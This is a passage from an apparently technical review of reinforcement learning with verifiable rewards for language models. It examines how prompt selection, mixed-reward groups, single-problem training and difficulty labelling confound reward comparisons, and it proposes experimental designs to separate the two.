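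Both results make sense if the answers cause the damage rather than the prompts. A very hard problem is one the model rarely answers correctly, so imitating a right answer may require large changes to the model. Imitating a typical wrong answer requires much smaller changes. The stored class names for hard ImageNet photos fit the same pattern. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the wrong answers in the largest dataset come from both solved and unsolved prompts, so the unsolved prompts might still do some harm that the solved ones outweigh.

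Hou and colleagues show that GRPO's results can be passed on through SFT, but most of their best data came from the GRPO-trained model. Whatever made that model generalise, including the prompts GRPO skipped, had already shaped those answers. With answers from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT stayed 7.1 points behind GRPO even with the full amount of data. The source and number of answers are therefore a better explanation of why earlier SFT runs fell short than of how GRPO produced such useful answers.

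## Does generalisation depend on how many prompts count, and which?

Prompt selection can mislead a comparison of rewards only if effective prompt coverage affects how well the trained model generalises. Researchers can test this by keeping the reward fixed and changing how many prompts the model trains on, or which ones. In the most extreme test of prompt count, a model trained on a single maths problem did almost as well as one trained on 1,209.

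### One problem, copied 128 times

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, drew 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR and compared training on all of them with training on one. Each batch held 128 prompts, so in the single-problem runs they filled it with 128 copies of the problem. The model wrote eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 per step. Runs on larger sets used the same batch size, so the number of answers per step did not change with the number of distinct problems.

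The main example asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The last step is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, but the stored answer is 12.8. In 128 attempts, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% and 12.8 in only 6.3%. If the verifier rejects 12.7, the model would score low on this problem at first, even though it can do the mathematics. At the first training step, about 52 of the 128 copies of the prompt would then produce a mixed group, with both accepted and rejected answers.

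The table shows averages over six maths benchmarks. The single problem is the wind problem in every row.

| Model | Before training | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | – | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
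| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the wind problem alone gave 95% of the gain from training on 1,209 problems. A geometry problem, also used alone, did slightly better and averaged 35.7. The wind problem's share of the gain was lower for other models, at 87% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 65% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 59% for the distilled model. The sixteen problems in the table, whose training accuracy had varied most in an earlier run, gave about 90% to 99% of the gain. Sixteen drawn at random gave 87% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no more than the wind problem alone. So adding more problems seems to help little once sixteen are well chosen. Yin and colleagues likewise got most of their mathematics gain from 1,000 prompts.

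These scores come from the checkpoint in each run, out of up to 100, with the best average on the same six benchmarks. Selecting checkpoints this way raises every score, especially for runs whose scores fluctuate most, and could easily explain the smaller gaps in the table.

### How much of the gain needs the right answer?

Much of the improvement has little to do with solving harder problems. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for any answer the verifier could parse, right or wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then averaged 29.2 after training on the wind problem and 28.7 after training on all 1,209 problems. About 11 of the 17 to 18 points gained under the ordinary reward therefore don't depend on rewarding only correct answers.

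The untrained model often fails to finish its answers. As many as 40% of its responses to MATH-500 end in repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After training, correct answers were about twice as common even when judged by a second language model told to ignore the box, so the improvement doesn't come just from putting existing answers in a box.

Subtracting the format gain leaves 5.8 points for the wind problem and 7.2 for the full set. The wind problem alone still gives about four fifths of the full set's remaining gain, but the comparison now rests on much smaller differences.

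Qwen2.5-Math-7B got most of the benefit of training on the wind problem without any training. When Wang and colleagues put the problem and a model-written solution in front of each test question, the model's average score rose from 22.4 to 37.4. Training on the problem raised it to 40.2. A single problem seems to be enough mainly because the model already has most of the ability that the tests measure. These results are weaker evidence about cases where the model has to learn something new.

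### Learning from a problem the model has solved

Training accuracy on the single problem neared 100% within 100 steps, but test scores kept rising. The average test score rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Late in training, the model's answers to the training problem mixed the correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems stayed readable.

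A group with eight right answers has zero advantage, so these late gains look impossible at first. But 128 copies give the model many chances to fail. If each copy forms its own group of eight, the formula for mixed groups gives these expected numbers per step:

| Accuracy on the training problem | Mixed groups among 128 copies |
|---|---|
| 95% | 43 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 |

A single failure in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65, while a single success gets +2.65, so training can keep discouraging rare mistakes long after the accuracy curve looks flat.

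The entropy bonus also helps updates continue. It still applies when every answer is right, and the variety it encourages leads to occasional mistakes, so some groups that would have had zero variance contain both right and wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found that the reward-driven part of the loss was still non-zero after step 100, which supports this account.

They also trained on the wind problem with different parts of the loss switched off, including weight decay, which steadily shrinks the model's weights.

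| Parts of the loss in use | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| KL penalty and weight decay | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4 | 8.8 |
| Reward | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Reward, KL penalty and weight decay | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| Reward and entropy bonus | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| All four | 74.8 | 17.5 |

The reward alone produces most of the gain. Weight decay makes no visible difference, which weakens the comparison with *grokking*, a delayed generalisation that depends heavily on such regularisation. Adding the entropy bonus to the other three parts raises the MATH-500 score by 4.0 points, or 20 problems. Without the bonus, the average hardly improved after about step 150, so the late gains seem to depend on it.

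The 63.4 from the entropy bonus without any reward is less impressive than it looks, because the format reward gives a similar result and the model's accuracy soon fell to zero as its output became random. Scores can also differ without any training effect. The run in the first row has no loss, so it can't change the model, but it scores 3.8 points more than the 36.0 of the downloaded model. Wang and colleagues trace gaps like this to the numerical precision in which the program saves the weights.

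### Which single problem?

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each of 14 problems separately. Twelve of these runs scored between 64.0% and 74.4% on MATH-500. Of those twelve, four scored 65.6% or less, about the same as training with the format reward, and six scored above 70%. The reward rule and the number of problems were the same in each run, so the choice of problem changed the score by up to ten points.

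The better problems were hard to predict. Wang and colleagues had ranked all 1,209 problems by how much training accuracy on each varied during an earlier run. Training on the problem ranked 7th or 11th gave a score of 64.0%, while training on the one ranked last gave 72.2%. A problem's topic didn't predict the results any better. The model scored 66.1% on number theory after training on a number theory problem, and 82.3% after training on a precalculus problem.

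A more controlled test uses a simplified version of the wind problem that asks only for the cube root of 2,048, the step the model most often got wrong. Training on it gave an average of 30.0, compared with 35.0 for the full problem and 28.7 for the format reward on all 1,209 prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the longer problem lets the model explore more ways of reasoning. The two versions probably also differ in pass rate, so the problem's content may not explain the whole gap.

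The other two of the 14 problems almost never earned a reward, one because its stored answer was wrong and one because it was too hard. The model still reached 54.0% and 45.0%, up from 36.0%. The reward-driven loss provided almost no training signal in these runs, so the entropy bonus probably produced most of the gain.

### A hard problem paired with an easy one

In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for choosing prompts by pass rate. They train on two problems, one that the model solves about once in eight attempts and one that it fails about once in eight. In a group of eight attempts, a single success on the hard problem and a single failure on the easy one get the largest possible advantages in magnitude, so the model gets strong examples of what to do and what to avoid.

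Each update uses both problems, with eight answers to each. At these pass rates, each problem gets a mix of right and wrong answers 66% of the time, so at the start about 12% of updates would contain no reward signal.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The high-variance pair is the top two problems in Wang and colleagues' ranking. WGRPO is Pang and colleagues' variant of GRPO. Pass@8 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in eight attempts, and the other two columns give single-attempt accuracy.

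| Training problems | Algorithm | AIME 2025 pass@8 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.5 | 34.5 | 45.8 |
| High-variance pair | GRPO | 16.8 | 46.7 | 67.5 |
| Hard and easy, main pair | GRPO | 16.3 | 47.6 | 58.3 |
| Hard and easy, main pair | WGRPO | 22.2 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Hard and easy, second pair | WGRPO | 26.5 | 61.2 | 75.1 |
| Hard and easy, third pair | WGRPO | 27.7 | 60.5 | 75.5 |
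| Hard and easy, fourth pair | WGRPO | 23.3 | 57.4 | 72.6 |
| 1,209 problems | GRPO | 25.2 | 61.5 | 76.2 |

Pang and colleagues' headline result is a rise from 16.8 to 22.2 on AIME 2025, but the comparison changes both the problems and the algorithm. Under plain GRPO, the main pair scores 0.5 points below the high-variance pair on AIME and 9.2 points below it on MATH-500. The untrained model scores 21.5 on the AIME measure, so most of the headline gain makes up for what the baseline lost in training.

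The change of algorithm is also puzzling, because WGRPO should give almost exactly the same updates as GRPO. WGRPO marks a right answer +1 and a wrong one −100, but GRPO's normalisation cancels this difference in scale. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute the remaining effect to limited numerical precision and to a small constant, 0.000001, in the denominator. But when eight answers are marked only as right or wrong, the standard deviation of any group containing both kinds is at least half a million times larger than that constant.

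Variation between runs may explain part of the 5.9-point AIME gap between the two algorithms. Pang and colleagues tried penalties of 50, 100, 200 and 500, which should all give the same advantages, but accuracy on AMC 2023 ranged from 41.0% to 48.0%.

The other pairs are better evidence that the choice of problems matters. Training on the second pair gives a score on AMC 2023 13.2 points higher than training on the main pair, with the same algorithm and selection rule. Training on two problems also gives results close to those from the full set on all three tests. If the run on 1,209 problems used the same batch size, it drew at most 1,000 problems in its 500 steps, which is less than one full pass.

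Each hard problem comes from AIME 2025, and Pang and colleagues describe removing only the main pair's problem from the test. If the others stayed in, memorising one would raise the AIME score by about three points, but it wouldn't explain the gains on AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

The selection rule is less convincing. All four pairs follow it, but their results differ from one another by more than the main pair's result differs from the high-variance pair's. Including both a rare success and a rare failure may help, but some other property of the problems seems to matter at least as much.

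### Easy, medium and hard subsets

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compares larger groups of problems. The researchers sorted them as Lu and colleagues did, into easy (the untrained model got all eight answers right), hard (it got all eight wrong) and medium. They left out problems like the 190 zero-variance ones described at the start, for which the KL penalty dominated the update.

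Medium problems gave the largest gains, easy ones gave smaller but stable gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full dataset. Lu and colleagues also got their best results with supervised fine-tuning on images when they left out the hard examples.

Problems labelled "easy" or "hard" may still have contributed to training. With a pass rate of 95%, a model gets all eight attempts right 66% of the time, so such a problem would later give a mixed group on about a third of its turns. Medium problems give mixed groups much more often, so they supply more useful groups over the same number of steps. Their lead may come partly from this extra signal.

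The researchers also widened the set of solvable problems in stages, from those solved within two attempts to those solved within eight. Scores almost always improved. But each stage made the set both larger and harder, so this experiment can't show whether the number of problems or their difficulty made the difference.

The researchers trained on one problem at a time, using ten each from the easy, medium and hard categories. Results varied most among the hard problems, some of which helped while many sharply lowered accuracy. In a representative hard run, the model moved much further from its starting point before earning a high reward than it did in the easy and medium runs.

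Some of the harmful problems were hard for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In one, the correct total cost of pills over 14 days is $574, but the stored answer is $41, the cost of a single day. In another, about how many rabbits and weasels remain, the expected answer is their sum, 96, but the model's answer was 64 and 32. Filtering out hard problems therefore also removes faulty labels and ambiguous questions. Some of the apparent effect of difficulty may come from data quality, in which case the same filter would help less on a cleaner dataset.

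### Filtering agent tasks by reward variance

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that act over several turns in tasks such as planning and web navigation. They describe a failure called *template collapse*, in which a model's reasoning looks varied but no longer depends on the prompt. To detect it, they calculate which prompt in the batch makes a given piece of reasoning most likely. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, this method would pick the right one out of 64 only by chance, or 1.56% of the time.

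Their explanation is based on an imbalance between the reward and the other parts of the loss. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradients. The gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same. On low-variance prompts, the KL and entropy gradient can therefore dominate, and it pushes the model in a direction that has little to do with the task.

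The proposed filter ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the batch's total variance. Suppose four prompts have four right answers out of eight, four others have one right answer and two have none. With a share of 50%, the filter keeps only three prompts, all with four right answers. It discards five mixed groups as well as the two zero-variance ones. Dynamic sampling would have kept all eight mixed groups.

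*RAGEN-2* reports that the filter improved both task performance and the link between reasoning and input in planning, maths, web navigation and code execution. This supports the idea that it matters which prompts contribute, but the filter also changes the balance between the reward and the regularisation. Lowering the KL and entropy coefficients might have a similar effect without dropping any mixed groups. In a run with no KL or entropy term, removing zero-variance groups couldn't help in the way *RAGEN-2* proposes.

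The one-example runs seem to show the opposite, since the entropy bonus helped on a problem with almost no reward variance. The two findings are compatible if the amount of reward signal matters. In the one-example runs, rare failures kept providing a reward signal that limited the extra variety. Without any reward, the entropy bonus soon ruined the model.

### Bringing skipped prompts back

If skipping prompts harms generalisation, restoring them should help. The sample-difficulty paper tries this in two ways. The simpler way is to rewrite hard problems backwards. For example, a problem might ask what Tim pays for 3 dozen eggs at $0.50 each, with the answer 18. The rewritten version gives the total of 18, hides the 3 and asks for it. Each number in a problem yields two such rewrites.

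Their second method, Reasoning Feature-Guided Optimization (RFGO), keeps the prompts and changes the reward. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers picked features that tend to be active on words associated with reasoning. When the verifier gives all eight answers the same mark, RFGO replaces the marks with scores for how strongly these features respond. It keeps the verifier's marks when they differ, but also adjusts the weight of individual tokens.

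| Training | AMC | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 41.0 | 72.2 | 10.0 | 25.4 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Hard problems | 39.8 | 65.0 | 3.3 | 15.8 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
| Hard problems, rewritten backwards | 43.4 | 68.4 | 13.3 | 26.5 | 32.7 | 36.9 |
| RFGO | 44.6 | 72.0 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 38.4 |

Rewriting raises the average for hard problems by six points, matching the full data. The reward rule stays the same, so this is fairly good evidence that more usable prompts can help. But rewriting also multiplies the number of prompts and changes the questions, so the gain has several possible causes.

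RFGO's 1.7-point lead over the full data comes from solving two more AIME problems and about three more AMC problems. It scores slightly lower on the other three tests. Even a larger lead would be weak evidence about coverage, because in the restored groups, as in HERO's all-wrong ones, the substitute scores alone determine what the model learns. RFGO favours the answers with the most reasoning-like activity, which may be confident but wrong.

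RL-ZVP, a 2026 method from Le, Jeon and colleagues, poses the same difficulty. According to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, it shapes the advantages of zero-variance prompts using the model's uncertainty at each token. A prompt with eight identical marks can then change the model, but the change depends on this uncertainty as well as the marks. An improvement over GRPO could come from the extra prompts, from the uncertainty signal or from both.

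### Transfer and retention

Most of this evidence comes from models trained and tested on maths. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the effects of maths training on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B transferred to ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions.

| Training problems | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 30.2 |
| Wind problem | 52.0 | 32.2 |
| Geometry problem | 55.8 | 33.4 |
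| 1,209 from DeepScaleR | 42.2 | 29.9 |
| 7,500 from MATH | 51.6 | 32.8 |

Training on the geometry problem gives a score 13.6 points higher on ARC-Easy than training on the 1,209 problems, although the two runs score almost the same on mathematics. Prompts can therefore affect transfer without affecting in-domain accuracy. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because training on 7,500 problems from MATH did about as well as training on the wind problem. The differences on ARC-Challenge are too small to provide much more evidence, and the scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

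The drop from 48.0 to 42.2 is also a loss of an existing skill. Pang and colleagues' results show another sign of forgetting. Under plain GRPO, both pairs lowered pass@8 on AIME 2025 by about five points while raising accuracy on the other two tests. Pang and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results don't show whether the better pairs would transfer to other subjects.

The sample-difficulty study measured retention within mathematics by testing its single-problem runs on MATH-500 problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. Easy and medium training problems usually preserved or improved this ability, while many hard ones damaged it. All single-problem runs scored zero on the test problems that the starting model had never solved in eight attempts.

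## How can an experiment separate the reward from the prompts?

Researchers who compare two rewards need to know which prompts each run learned from, but the comparisons described so far left almost no record of this. Keeping a record is easy, because the training program already has nearly all the numbers. Making two runs learn from the same prompts is much harder. Four experimental designs can partly achieve this, but each has a flaw.

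### What to log

For every prompt at every step, the log should contain:

- whether the program sampled the prompt or skipped it
- all G rewards, under the training reward and under the reward it is being compared with
- the advantages that went into the update
- the length of each answer

These entries are enough to find the mixed groups and calculate distinct coverage and the effective number of prompts. Other researchers can also use the raw rewards to apply a different weighting formula.

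Before paying for a training run, a team could score the same answers from one model with both rewards to see which prompts each reward would select. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does something similar with stored answers. It scores 48 answers per prompt with two rewards, counts the pairs that tie under each reward, then repeats the count for smaller groups drawn from the 48.

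Published logs tend to count how often the program sampled each prompt. *CERO* (2026), a method for allocating answers to prompts, compares its counts with those of plain GRPO. Under CERO, 57.5% of prompts got 0.84 times an equal share of the sampling, 27.8% got 1.12 times and 14.7% got 1.40 times. Under GRPO, nearly all prompts were at the two lower levels. The levels are in the ratio 3:4:5, so the program probably sampled most prompts three, four or five times. But a prompt can be sampled five times without ever producing a group of answers with mixed rewards. *SCOPE-RL* reports the share of prompts with varied rewards, but not which prompts they are.

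Researchers can compare two runs' lists of contributing prompts using the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. In the invented pool of 1,000 prompts at G = 8, an exact verifier and one that accepts 10% of wrong answers would produce lists with a similarity of about 0.43 after one pass. Two passes with the same verifier and an unchanged model would reach only 0.62, so about two thirds of the gap between 0.43 and 1 is due to chance. The overlap between two rewards is therefore hard to interpret without the overlap between two runs that use the same reward.

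Adaptive methods can vary even more between runs. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) tested a curriculum that adjusts its pace to the model's results on the number game Countdown. The curriculum moved to harder problems early with three random seeds but stayed near its default pace with a fourth.

### How many answers does a difficulty label need?

Grouping prompts by difficulty makes a log easier to read, but a few answers per prompt aren't enough to sort them reliably. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how unreliable such labels are, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1,023 problems from MATH. They called a problem hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time, then asked how similar two lists of hard problems would be if the model attempted every problem afresh for each list.

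| Answers per prompt | Jaccard similarity of the two lists |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

At 0.63, two lists of 100 problems would have about 77 in common.

The figures are calculated from h, the chance that a prompt gets the label "hard" in one round of answers. The chance that it gets the label in both rounds is h², and in at least one, 2h − h². The expected similarity is the sum of h² over all prompts divided by the sum of 2h − h². Chakma and colleagues estimated the pass rates behind h from 128 answers per prompt, so the last two rows are projections beyond their data. They also fixed predictions of 0.81 for 40 answers and 0.84 for 64 before collecting any, and the measured values were slightly higher, at 0.85 and 0.87. The figures depend on how many prompts lie near the 10% line, so another model or dataset would need its own calculation.

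Training several models and combining their labels doesn't solve the problem. With 32 answers per prompt, two lists from the same model had a similarity of 0.80, and lists from separately trained models had a similarity of 0.75, so most of the disagreement between training runs was sampling noise. The rule for combining labels mattered more. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) had excluded prompts that never earned a reward during training from their "unlearnable" set. Starting from 292 hard prompts, Chakma and colleagues got a set of 74 when they excluded every prompt that went unrewarded in at least one of five runs, and a set of 228 when they excluded only those that went unrewarded in all five.

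The stricter rule removed 218 prompts as never rewarded. When a model later attempted each of them 128 times, it solved 116 at least once, so a prompt logged as never rewarded may still be solvable. With a budget of 128 answers per prompt, making one estimate from all of them is better than splitting them into four rounds of 32 and keeping only the prompts labeled hard in every round. The single estimate gave a similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the four rounds.

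### The prompts that remain late in training

Chakma and colleagues also counted the steps at which each prompt produced a mixed group. The table shows the average count per run for each of the three sets of prompts that Chen, He and Zhao defined, along with the growth in average reward.

| Group | Contributing steps | Reward gain per 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlearnable" | 2.14 | 0.042 |
| Learnable | 3.13 | 0.112 |
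| Easy | 5.26 | 0.380 |

Easy prompts contributed about two and a half times as often as the "unlearnable" ones but improved nine times as fast, so the number of contributions explains only part of the gap. Of the 156 prompts in this analysis, 35 contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt but still improved slowly. What the model learns from a mixed group evidently differs from prompt to prompt, and counting contributions doesn't measure that difference. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) likewise found that among prompts with a non-zero gradient, some give a much stronger signal than others.

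The log also becomes harder to interpret as training goes on, because different prompts contribute near the end than at the start. Chakma and colleagues warn that the average reward of the remaining prompts is a poor measure of progress, and they compare rates of improvement instead. Comparing two rewards is harder still, because each reward changes which prompts remain. To avoid this problem, both models can attempt every prompt in a fixed test set at regular intervals, whether or not it still contributes to training.

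### Four designs and how far anyone has tried them

| Design | What the runs have in common | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | The prompts they sample | In use, often without a check for drift |
| Replayed prompts | One run's list of contributing prompts | A proposal, with close relatives on toy tasks |
| Crossed selection and scoring | The rule that selects prompts | A proposal; published experiments cross other factors |
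| Reweighting | Each prompt's total weight | In use to correct for pruning, but a proposal for comparing rewards |

### Starting from a shared pool

The simplest design removes the prompts that only one reward can use:

1. The starting model writes many answers to each prompt.
2. Both rewards score all of them.
3. The researchers keep the prompts whose answers vary under both rewards.
4. Two copies of the model train on these prompts in the same order, one with each reward.

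Step 1 needs more than one group per prompt. In the invented pool, 289 prompts give a mixed group on one pass with the exact verifier, but only about 221 of them (77%) would do so again on a second pass with the same model.

The larger flaw is that the two sets of contributing prompts diverge once training starts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) shows how quickly a set can change. It compares a correct-answer reward with a majority-vote reward, starting both runs from the same model and giving them the same 256 prompts at each step. It also tests the model on one fixed batch before training and after 20 steps. The number of prompts that the model answered sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly rose from 125 of 256 to 165. Among these, the number with mostly right answers stayed at 84, so the whole net increase came from prompts that the model still usually failed, which rose from 41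 to 81.

That measurement follows one model, so it doesn't show how far apart the two runs were. But it does show that using the same data order controls only which prompts the program samples. *SAGE*'s one-off filter and Yin and colleagues' comparison have the same weakness.

A shared pool is still useful for short runs. Researchers can test it with both rewards every few steps and stop the comparison when the overlap falls clearly below the overlap between two runs with the same reward. The result applies to early training on prompts that both rewards can use.

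### Replaying one run's prompts in another

Replay measures the score after a full training run with reward B on the prompts that reward A selected. In the earlier notation for separating reward from selection, this score is Y(B, s_A).

1. One copy trains with reward A, and the program saves the contributing prompts and their weights at every step.
2. The researchers restore the starting weights.
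3. A second copy trains on the saved prompts in the same order. It writes its own answers, and reward B scores them.
4. The program gives each prompt the weight it had in the first run.

The flaw is that a prompt with varied rewards under A may have identical rewards under B. Suppose A is the verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and B is the exact one. A's first pass through the pool puts 533 prompts on the list. Only about 246 of them, or 46%, would give a mixed group under B, and 171 never could because the model can't solve them. Replaying B's list under A works better, since about 246 of its 289 prompts, or 85%, would give a mixed group.

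A baseline that doesn't depend on the group keeps tied groups in the update. With a fixed baseline of 0.25, each answer in a group of eight wrong answers gets an advantage of −0.25, and each answer in a group of eight right answers gets +0.75. A critic also keeps tied groups in the update by predicting the baseline, as in Yin and colleagues' runs. Both copies have to use the same kind of baseline, or the comparison changes the algorithm as well as the reward.

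However, a baseline helps on prompts where the sampled answers tie by chance, but not on prompts where reward B never distinguishes one answer from another. On prompts the model can't solve, for example, the exact verifier's updates still cancel out on average. Prompts where reward B never distinguishes answers therefore have to come off both lists.

No published RLVR experiment seems to have replayed one reward's contributing prompts under another reward. The similarly named *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) describes a different method, which reuses prompts with pass rates near 50% later in the *same* run.

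### Giving two copies the same rewards

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) reports the closest published experiment. It uses the *yoked* design from animal learning, in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one controls those outcomes. Schulz used paired copies of Qwen3-0.6B and a game in which the model chooses A or B twice.

In the cleaner of two experiments, both copies trained with the same prompt and the same prewritten answers. Every update contained eight plays of the game and rewarded exactly two. In one copy the rewards always went to the plays with B followed by A, and in the other they went to two plays at random, so the copies differed only in which plays were rewarded. Both then learned a new three-step task. Over the first eight updates, the probability of giving the right sequence rose 8.67 percentage points more in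 the copy rewarded for B followed by A, and that copy gained more in all 16 pairs.

This is good evidence that a reward can have its own effect when selection is identical. However, it comes from a toy game with a single training prompt, and Schulz measured how fast the model learned something new, not how well it generalised.

In the other experiment, the copies wrote their own answers, and the second copy received the first one's rewards whatever it wrote. They soon behaved differently. The first gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the second in 634. The answers can therefore diverge even when the rewards match, just as the mixed groups can diverge even when the sampled prompts match. Copies that only imitated the first copy's answers got most of its benefit, 3.35 points out of 3.81.

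Prewritten answers prevent this, but the model then no longer learns from its own answers. Schulz cites an experiment by Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney in which an active agent learned a task but a passive agent, trained on exactly the data the active agent had generated, did not.

The yoked design suggests a control for RLVR that nobody seems to have run. One copy of the model trains normally with a verifier. If two of its eight answers to a prompt are right, the second copy gets a reward of 1 for two of its own eight answers, chosen at random. Both groups of rewards have the same mean and standard deviation, so each prompt has the same weight in both runs at every step. Ties don't cause a problem, because the second copy's rewards don't depend on its answers. The difference in final scores would show what the verifier's information adds when selection is the same.

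A third run with an ordinary coin flip would then isolate the effect of prompt selection under an uninformative reward. For *Spurious Rewards*, this could show how much of the 7.7-point gap between the verifier and the coin-flip reward came from the prompts. Gupta and Joshi consider the debate about random rewards unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

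Reversing a reward's sign is a simpler control, because equal rewards stay equal. *LocusRL* (2026) reversed a dense reward for a game-playing model while leaving the reward for winning unchanged. The model played much worse with all three seeds. But adding the dense reward with its original sign worked no better than using the reward for winning alone. A model can therefore respond strongly to a reward without benefiting from it.

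### Letting one reward select and the other score

The crossed design uses both rewards in every run but gives them separate jobs. At each step:

1. The current model writes G answers to each candidate prompt.
2. Both rewards score every answer.
3. The program keeps the groups that are mixed under the *selecting* reward.
4. It calculates the advantages from the *scoring* reward.

Two rewards give four combinations of reward and prompts. Suppose V is an exact verifier, P is a reward that gives partial credit, and the models get the following invented scores on unfamiliar problems.

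| | V selects | P selects |
|---|---|---|
| V scores | 50 | 51 |
| P scores | 52 | 59 |

An ordinary comparison would find only the nine-point gap between 50 and 59. Changing only the scoring reward adds 2 points, changing only the selecting reward adds 1, and making both changes adds 6 more than the sum of the two. This extra amount is the *interaction*:

59 − 52 − 51 + 50 = 6

Partial credit would add 2 points on the verifier's prompts and 8 points on its own prompts. Reporting only the average of 5 would hide the main finding that partial credit helps mostly on prompts the verifier leaves out.

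The design itself can produce part of such an interaction. When P selects and V scores, the batch fills with groups to which V gives eight identical marks. If P gives nearly every group varied rewards, as a reward model does, then only about 37 of 128 selected groups in the invented pool would carry any signal from V. The program could keep drawing until it has 128 groups that are mixed under both rewards, but V alone would have selected the same groups. The 51 in the table is therefore close to 50 partly by construction. The design is more informative for rewards that disagree in both directions, such as two verifiers that make different mistakes.

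The selecting reward also controls only whether a group enters the batch, while the scoring reward still affects the group's weight through its standard deviation. To let the selecting reward set the weight too, the program can rescale each group's advantages. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026), which trains diffusion language models, uses two controls of this kind. One keeps the total of a prompt's weighting factors but makes them equal, so that 2 and 1 become 1.5 and 1.5. The other multiplies all advantages by one number so that their overall size matches plain GRPO's.

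Another limit is that the design crosses selection *rules*, not fixed lists of prompts. Each of the four models changes in its own way, so even two runs with the same rule will end up with different lists.

Published experiments cover parts of this design. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), which stores groups of answers for reuse, comes close to one of the mixed cells. On geometry problems, its training reward includes credit for correct formatting, so answers in a group can earn different rewards even if they are all equally right or wrong. The paper therefore argues for choosing which groups to store by the correctness of their answers. *SEAL* (2026) tests four combinations of an adaptive or fixed training environment with adaptive or uniform weights, but the same verifier scores all of them. Mao and colleagues crossed the model that wrote the answers with the model that trained on them.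 Nobody seems to have run all four combinations of the reward used for selection and the reward used for scoring.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* comes closest to a single row of the table because it tests several selection rules with one reward. At each step, its filter considers 24 prompts and trains on eight, taking the six with predicted pass rates closest to 50% and two at random. This goes through the dataset three times as fast as plain GRPO, so a control run matched that speed by training on eight prompts chosen at random from the same 24. The filter beat this control by 1.7 points with Qwen3-0.6B and by about 1 point with Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the choice of prompts mattered, not just the speed. When the filter targeted a predicted pass rate of 25% instead, accuracy fell by 2.8 points with Qwen3-0.6B and by 1.0 with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

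The same experiments are evidence against using the number of mixed groups as a summary. At the standard learning rate, the filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some of them. Accuracy rose mainly where the model was likely to fail more than half of the candidate prompts, because in those settings the filter shifted training towards easier ones.

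### Reweighting to a common distribution

A program can reweight the prompts in a batch instead of changing which ones enter it. If a prompt has probability m_q of giving a mixed group, multiplying its update by 1/m_q gives every prompt the same expected weight. With the exact verifier and G = 8, the factor is about 1 for the coin-flip prompts in the pool, 3 for the hard ones and 13 for the easy ones. A second run with another reward would use its own probabilities to give its prompts that same expected weight.

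Researchers have to apply these factors during training, as DPPO does when it rescales its updates. Researchers in other fields often reweight their records after collecting them, but a finished training run leaves only one model, which every update has already shaped.

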